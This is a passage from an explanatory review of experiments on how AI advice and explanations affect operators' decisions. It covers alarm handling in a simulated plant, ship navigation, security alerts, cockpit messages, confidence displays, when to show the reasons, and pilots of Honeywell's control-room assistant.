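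Comparing the fourth group with the third shows the effect of the panel. For the first two faults, the panel clearly sped up reactions and recoveries and reduced the number of alarms. In the alarm flood, people with the panel acknowledged more alarms, but their failure rate did not measurably differ from the third group's.

The researchers then built two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success, a network that allows for links between variables and a logistic regression.

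| | Basic alarms, paper | Sorted alarms, paper | Sorted alarms, screen | Sorted alarms, screen, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fault, network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Second fault, regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Alarm flood, network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Alarm flood, regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Both models show the AI group doing best with the second fault, but their results differ for the flood. The network puts the group with sorted alarms and paper procedures well ahead, while the regression puts the AI group first. The regression's design makes that result more likely, because it gives the four groups a single coefficient, as if they were steps on a scale, and so favours a steady rise or fall from the first group to the last. The network can give each group its own result, but with about 20 people in each, a few participants who did well or badly by chance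 could change the order.

Both models estimated that the AI group had a less than 50% chance of success in the flood. The panel could recommend a cooling temperature, but participants had to keep adjusting it while other alarms arrived. Abbas and colleagues found that people with the AI deviated more from its recommendations in the flood, took longer to act and opened more procedures, perhaps to verify the advice. They also rated the work more demanding than they had before the flood.

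There may even be a sign of harm in the flood scenario, where Mietkiewicz and colleagues report average response times of 788 seconds without the panel and 680 with it. Amazu and colleagues use "response time" in this scenario for roughly how long participants kept the reactor temperature from spiking, so a longer time is better. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same definition, participants with the panel lost control almost two minutes sooner, though the difference could be due to chance.

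In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues), the group with sorted alarms and paper procedures also rated the help they got from procedures slightly higher than the other groups did. A plant would need better evidence than this before going back to paper, but the result is a good reason to test an AI panel during an alarm flood as well as on single faults.

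The 2025 analysis also tested whether awareness scores could predict who would fail. Participants with higher SART scores failed less often, even after allowing for the scenario and their workload ratings. (This is the result to expect from the usual formula, so the odd equation is probably a misprint.) SPAM scores did not add enough to the prediction to stay in the model.

This does not show that SART measures awareness better, because participants filled it in after each scenario. Someone who had just overheated a reactor was unlikely to report understanding events well, so the failure could have lowered the score rather than poor awareness causing the failure. The questionnaires also did not improve the predictions. The model that included them was right 84% of the time, compared with 86% for one that used only the scenario, the group and data from the simulator's log.

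Those logs could be useful in a real control room because collecting them takes none of the operator's time. Other things being equal, participants who opened more of the plant's schematic displays failed less often. This fits the idea that operators do better when they keep checking the plant, but confident participants may have had more time to open displays.

### Thirty-four ship navigators

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, comes closer to testing reasons separately from advice. Its participants were 34 navigators, an improvement on student volunteers. They interpreted an autonomous system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water.

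The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The four levels of transparency differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. In the pump example, the decision would be "start P-102", the planned actions would be the order of the steps, the reasoning would be the blocked strainer, and the input data would be the pressure reading.

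Greater transparency improved professional navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, except at its second level, understanding. With more transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. This result strongly favors explanations for professionals, because operators most need help in complex situations.

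However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to be careful about extending the principle to time-critical applications. A navigator with several minutes before two ships come close can spare the extra time more easily than an operator with 12 seconds left at the pump.

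Operators took longer to understand the explained alerts, but their workload ratings stayed the same. This can happen because the ratings measure how hard the work felt, and reading clear text for a few more seconds may not feel hard. A plant that relied on NASA-TLX ratings alone could therefore approve an explained alert without noticing that it slowed operators down.

Understanding the system's reasoning is also different from understanding the situation at sea. A navigator can correctly understand that the system is turning to avoid a ferry and still not know about a fishing boat that the system has overlooked. Displaying the reasoning should make questions about it easier to answer, because the answers are on the screen. Correct answers to those questions don't show whether the display also helps the navigator notice the fishing boat, which is what matters when the system is wrong.

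### Questions the text cannot answer

The same problem would affect any test of an AI-written explanation. The text for P-101 includes the words "suction pressure and motor current have fallen", so an operator who has read it can answer a question about suction pressure without looking at the gauge. SAGAT would then test memory of the sentence. Under SPAM, the sentence is still on the screen, so the group given explanations would reply faster even if it paid no attention to the plant. If the explanation was wrong about the pressure, the operator would repeat the mistake.

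Researchers could separate the two by asking some questions that the text answers and some that it does not.

| Question | Is the answer in the text? | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Has suction pressure at P-101 fallen? | Yes | The operator read the text or looked at the gauge |
| Is the reactor temperature rising? | No | The operator is still watching the rest of the plant |
| If P-102 also runs short of water, where would you look? | No | The operator understands how the pumps are connected |

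If explanations raised scores on the first question alone, operators would have learned only what was in the text. Higher scores on the third would be much better evidence of understanding. Lower scores on the second would suggest that reading had distracted operators from the plant, as reading apparently distracted people in Price and colleagues' site-guarding task.

The formaldehyde trials could not make these distinctions because participants had either the whole panel or none of it. Those who had it got an earlier warning, a named fault, a shorter procedure and an exact setting all at once. To isolate the effect of the text, a trial would need to give every group the same alarm and recommendation at the same moment. One group would see only those. A second would also see the bare readings for flow, suction pressure and motor current. A third would see the full explanation, which adds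 the inference that the strainer is blocked. Comparing the second group with the other two would show how much of any improvement came from the readings alone.

Researchers should ask the questions at a fixed time after the alarm, say 20 seconds, whether or not the operator has acted. They should also leave some alarms without questions and compare response times only on those, so that the questions do not distort the comparison.

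Good answers to the SPAM questions would only predict how an operator might cope without the aid. None of the three formaldehyde scenarios removed the panel or made it seriously wrong, so they didn't test whether operators with lower SPAM scores were worse at recovering when that happens. A direct test would give operators correct advice on several faults, then wrong or missing advice on another, and time how long they take to make the plant safe.

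That test needs many operators because it works properly only once per person. After one bad recommendation, operators will watch the plant more closely, and their later results will no longer show how months of good advice had affected them. Thirty licensed operators divided among the three groups would provide only ten first failures per group. If 40% recovered in one group and 70% in another, the difference would be three people, which could easily be chance.

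## Text, figures or graphics, and when to show them

The proposed pump alarm trial would show every group its text when the alarm sounds. In most of the experiments where explanations did harm, people also read prose while they were deciding. If the reasons themselves caused the harm, a plant should leave them out. But if reading prose while deciding caused it, an operator might do better with a small graph of suction pressure, or with the same 51 words ten minutes earlier.

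### Four formats for a security alert

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared text with other ways of explaining cybersecurity alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, with a recommendation from an AI. They saw four alerts in each of four formats, which might look like this at the pump:

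- Confidence display: a bar filled to 84%.
- Text: two or three sentences that lead from an observation to a conclusion, such as "Flow and suction pressure have fallen together, so the strainer is probably blocked."
- Counterfactual, which states what would change the AI's verdict: "If suction pressure were normal, the likely cause would be a faulty flow meter."
- Confidence with optional text: the bar, with sentences that open on a click.

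| | Confidence display | Text | Counterfactual | Confidence with optional text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed their first answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Text was the fastest format but only the third most accurate. The format that combined confidence with optional text took 2.4 seconds longer but was 11 percentage points more accurate. An operator with 30 seconds would usually accept that delay for the added accuracy.

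Rajhans's experiment cannot show whether explanations help, because every recommendation came with one. Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong or what people did when it was, so the higher scores could come entirely from people accepting more correct advice. The paper's "trust calibration" score for each format comes from an ordinary trust questionnaire, which does not measure whether people relied on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong.

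The experiment was also small. Participants made 96 decisions with each format, so the 11-point gap is about ten alerts. If the alerts were all about equally hard, chance alone would typically shift the gap by six points in either direction. It is therefore surprising that Rajhans reports the gap as far beyond chance (*p* = 0.002). Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and calls the resulting design guidelines preliminary.

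The counterfactual is the most interesting of the four formats for a control room because a good one includes a reading that would be different if the advice were wrong, which gives the operator something to check. Participants spent about seven seconds per alert inspecting the counterfactuals and found them the most demanding format. Some came with sliders for trying out other values, though, so a single fixed sentence might be less demanding.

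### Pictures and sentences

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 online participants to soft-boil eggs in an imaginary machine by adjusting settings such as egg temperature and altitude. An AI suggested settings that were slightly off, and participants had five attempts at each egg. For the first three eggs, they saw only the suggested settings. For the next three, they also saw which settings to adjust and which to leave alone, shown as a bar chart, a list of rules or a sentence or two from GPT-4.

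Participants succeeded with 29% of eggs without the explanations and 54% with them, and the three formats did not measurably differ. The second half of the title has weaker support than the first. Everyone cooked without explanations first, so some of the improvement could be practice. The explanations also told people which settings to change, so they were closer to better advice than to reasons for the original advice.

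The comparison of formats is fairer because the three groups of 71 people had the same amount of practice. But the text was very short and nobody had a deadline, so a 51-word paragraph could still do worse than a chart when an operator has 12 seconds.

Format did matter in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, where people who got the AI's route in words accepted more wrong exits than people who saw it as a highlighted line. Maze directions are hard to check in words, but egg settings are numbers, which are about as easy to read in a sentence as on a chart.

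The best format therefore probably depends on what the explanation contains. At the pump, an operator could see at a glance from two falling lines on a graph that flow and suction pressure dropped together over four minutes. But the words "strainer blocked" name the fault faster than most drawings would.

Research in intensive care has found similar results. *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, a systematic review, found that computer-written summaries of a patient's condition did not improve clinicians' decisions compared with graphs of the patient's measurements over time. The review cites only two studies for this, and it mostly covers prototypes from before today's language models. The finding may still be relevant to plant operators because they, like intensive care staff, watch a system that changes from minute to minute.

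### Icons in the cockpit

Pilots have to read while doing something else, which makes them a better guide to control rooms than participants in an imaginary egg-cooking task. In *ATCion*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 12 pilots land a simulated light aircraft while repeating back instructions from air traffic control. The pilots heard every instruction. In one condition they also saw it as text in their line of sight, and in another as icons with a few words underneath.

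Pilots repeated instructions more accurately with the icons than with voice alone. Out of 60 messages in each condition, they missed none with icons, three with text and two with voice alone. The researchers report no significant difference in accuracy between icons and text, so their data don't fully support their conclusion that icons improved accuracy over text. Pilots rated the icons as better at reducing the need to memorise instructions.

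Showing the message on the screen at all seems to help more than the choice between text and icons. With voice alone, accuracy fell from 85.4% for short messages to 48.9% for long ones. With text or icons, the drop was not significant. Pilots with less than 100 hours in command scored higher with icons than with text (88.2% against 82.4%), while more experienced pilots scored slightly higher with text (87.2% against 85.8%). With 12 pilots, both differences could easily be chance.

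Air traffic control also suits icons unusually well, because controllers use a small set of standard phrases. Lyu and colleagues needed 30 icons to cover the most important ones, and they recommend keeping text for unusual instructions. A plant could design an icon for "standby pump ready", but not for a fault nobody has seen before. The messages were instructions without reasons, and they were always correct, so the experiment did not test whether icons help people catch errors.

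### A chatbot against a dashboard

When people need to compare many values, a display that keeps all the values in view has an advantage over text. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager answered three questions about a simulated factory, using either a dashboard of charts and filters or a chatbot built on GPT-4o that could look up the same data. The first question only required finding the day with the lowest consumption. The other two required combining more information.

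| | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question: accuracy | 86% | 93% |
| Simple question: seconds | 118 | 81 |
| Harder question: accuracy | 83% | 87% |
| Harder question: seconds | 181 | 209 |
| Hardest question: accuracy | 50% | 47% |
| Hardest question: seconds | 339 | 380 |

Managers were clearly faster with the chatbot on the simple question. On the other two questions, they were slower with it on average, though those differences could be due to chance, and the chatbot's small lead in accuracy disappeared. Managers rated their workload lower with the chatbot, but this advantage also shrank after the first question.

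Figliè and colleagues suggest that chatbot users had to remember earlier answers and ask follow-up questions to compare them, whereas the dashboard kept the values on screen. The questions always came in the same order, so another possible explanation is that dashboard users struggled at first and then learned their way around.

This study tested how managers find information, with no alerts and no advice to accept or reject. They also spent minutes on the task, with generous time limits and no countdown. The result suggests that in a control room, a sentence could be a good way to answer "What is wrong with P-101?" but a poor way to show which of 25 alarms came first and what changed in between.

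### Confidence figures

A confidence figure takes less reading than any other explanation, and it might help operators see when an alert deserves a closer look. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this with 131 students, who had 25 seconds per mission to accept or reject an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle. The aid was right 75% of the time. Each student did 100 missions with charts of the aid's calculations and 100 without. On every mission, about half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time).

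As in similar experiments, the charts helped students accept correct advice (they accepted 91% of it, up from about 86%) but did not help them reject wrong advice. The confidence ratings had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

Students did pay attention to the ratings, as their decisions on the two kinds of mission show:

| | Aid "somewhat" confident | Aid "highly" confident |
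|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 12.0 | 10.3 |

Students who saw the aid's confidence ratings were more cautious when the rating was lower and less cautious when it was higher, so overall they followed as many wrong recommendations as students who saw no ratings. In every 100 missions, the aid gave 20 wrong recommendations rated "somewhat" confident, and students who saw the ratings followed about five of them. It gave another five rated "highly" confident, and they followed about two. Both groups therefore followed about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations.

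The charts helped no more on missions with a low rating than on the others, although the researchers had thought a low rating might send people to the charts to look for the mistake. A low rating made students doubt the advice, but it didn't make them better at finding out whether it was wrong.

Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes one in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. If such advice were right 60% of the time, always rejecting it would do more harm than good.

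Alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", have also worked better than alarms that are only on or off. People in those experiments had a second task, and the researchers suggest that people with less time to check advice depend more on a rating. That would favour showing confidence figures in an alarm flood, if they are accurate. A plant would have to check this on its own system by counting how often advice marked "84%" is right.

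### Four moments to show the reasons

A plant that has settled on a format still has to decide when the explanation should appear. There are at least four options.

| When the reasons appear | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| With the alarm, before the operator has a view | They direct the operator's first look at the gauges | The operator may adopt the AI's view, and reading delays the response |
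| After the operator has formed a view | The operator has an answer to compare with the AI's | Forming that view takes time |
| When the operator asks | They cost almost nothing if nobody opens them | The operator may not open them when it matters |
| Before any alarm sounds | The operator has time to read and check | Some predicted faults never happen |

The first arrangement is the usual one, and most experiments in this field tested either it or the second. It is unclear how much harm comes from seeing the AI's answer first, because the order effect in the dermatology experiments could have been chance.

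### Making people decide first

"Cognitive forcing functions" are measures that interrupt the quick acceptance of an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and rules requiring a doctor to consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first. An AI system can do something similar by hiding its recommendation until the user has answered, or by asking the user why the recommendation might be wrong.

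Such measures have reduced overreliance in several experiments, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. The measures also do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study (n = 373) of decisions about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept an answer without checking it.

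Deciding first can take too long under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, it added 14 seconds for people working against timers. With a similar delay, the operator with 30 seconds at the pump would have only eight seconds for anything besides reading the alarm and starting P-102, too few to read the 51-word explanation. For an operator with ten minutes to act, it would take about 2% of the time.

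A plant could have operators answer a short question, rather than make a full diagnosis, before they see the AI's recommendation. For P-101, the question might be whether suction pressure is low, normal or high. Answering would take a few seconds and require looking at the gauge. This might preserve some of the benefit of a full diagnosis in less time, but the question would also reveal what the AI treats as important.

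Making people wait is unlikely to be enough alone. In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore and colleagues gave students six seconds to view each mission before the aid's advice appeared. The screen hid the vehicles' scores during that time, so students could judge how hard the mission was but could not yet choose a vehicle. Showing the aid's calculations did not help students use its advice more accurately, and the researchers suspect that the preview may have weakened the usual benefit.

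For a step that is easy to reverse, such as starting a standby pump, the screen could also show only the recommendation at first and add the explanation once the pump is running. Reading it would not delay the action, and the text could tell the operator what to watch for: "Flow should recover within a minute. If it does not, look upstream of both pumps." An explanation shown this late could not prevent a wrong first action, so this order would be a bad choice for steps that are hard to undo. None of the experiments described here tested it.

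### Letting operators choose

If an explanation opens on request, operators can decide whether they need it, so the system does not have to estimate what each operator already knows.

Tatasciore and colleagues ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in which an aid's calculations were always visible on some missions, always hidden on others, and optional on the rest. Displaying the calculations caused no delay and little clutter, but students chose to see them on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. About a fifth of all the students never chose to see them.

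Students did not make more accurate decisions when they could choose the level of detail than when it was fixed at high or low. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of right advice when they could choose, 92% when the calculations were always visible, and 88% when they were always hidden. The three arrangements did not measurably differ in how often students rejected wrong advice. In the first experiment, but not the second, students rated their workload higher when they could choose.

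This is weaker evidence against giving operators a choice than it looks, because the calculations themselves helped little in these two experiments. The students were also still learning the task, and experienced operators might know better when they need more detail.

Students opened the calculations more often for missions they rated as difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. That could be a problem in a plant, where some of the worst errors happen on alerts that look easy. If a closed valve upstream produces the familiar signs of a blocked strainer, an experienced operator may see no reason to open the explanation.

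Letting people choose what to read seems to save time. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who requested information as they needed it decided faster than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. A reasonable compromise would be to show everyone the eight-word reason for the pump alarm and put the rest behind a click. Rajhans's most accurate format was similar, but had a confidence bar instead of a short reason.

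### Ten minutes before the alarm

Reading time matters much less if the explanation arrives before the emergency. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, a control-room product that predicts trouble from plant data and uses language models to advise operators about it. Honeywell released it in April 2026 after pilots with the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. The company says that predictions in those pilots came an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm incident would normally have occurred.

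Reading 51 words would take about 4% of a five-minute warning. The operator would then have time to open another display, look at the suction gauge and ask a colleague to inspect the strainer, none of which is realistic with 30 seconds to act.

Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) gives more detail about a pilot of an AI assistant in Port Arthur, Texas. The coker unit there heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products. If steam pressure drops, a compressor can shut down and the refinery may have to burn off gas. Thomas Klein, who works on process control at the refinery, said the assistant predicted pressure dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and that operators had acted on at least two of its alerts.

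That is promising, but neither account gives the number of false warnings, the number of dips the system missed, or any figures for operators' accuracy or workload. Nobody compared the assistant with an equally early warning that gave no reasons, so a single line such as "Steam pressure may drop in 15 minutes" might have worked just as well. The test of the AI panel in the simulated formaldehyde plant had the same problem, since the panel also warned people earlier.

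Whether operators keep reading the text could depend on how many warnings are false. Suppose a system makes a prediction every ten minutes, and a real pressure dip happens once in ten days. The system catches 90% of dips and gives a false warning in 1% of quiet periods. Over ten days, it would make 1,440 predictions and give, on average, about 14 false warnings and 0.9 true ones. Only about one warning in 17 would be real, although about 99% of the system's predictions would be right. Operators might reasonably stop reading the explanations after a few weeks.

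An early explanation can also be harder to check. Ten minutes before the flow alarm at P-101, suction pressure may have fallen only slightly, and the operator would have to decide whether the change meant anything. If they accept that the strainer is clogging, they may also blame the next alarm on it, even if that alarm has another cause. But they would have several minutes to notice that the readings were not changing as they would with a clogging strainer.

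The Port Arthur pilot also included guidance for alarms that have already sounded, based on past events, earlier responses and plant drawings. The guidance covers more than 300 measurement points, and Control Global reports that the refinery's experts approved it. AI models prepare it offline, which could avoid a 15-second wait for new text during an emergency and gives the experts a chance to remove invented facts. Klein said the guidance was most valuable to new operators, and the refinery is still evaluating it. Because it draws on past events, it will probably help least when a fault is new to the refinery, which is also when experienced operators most need help.
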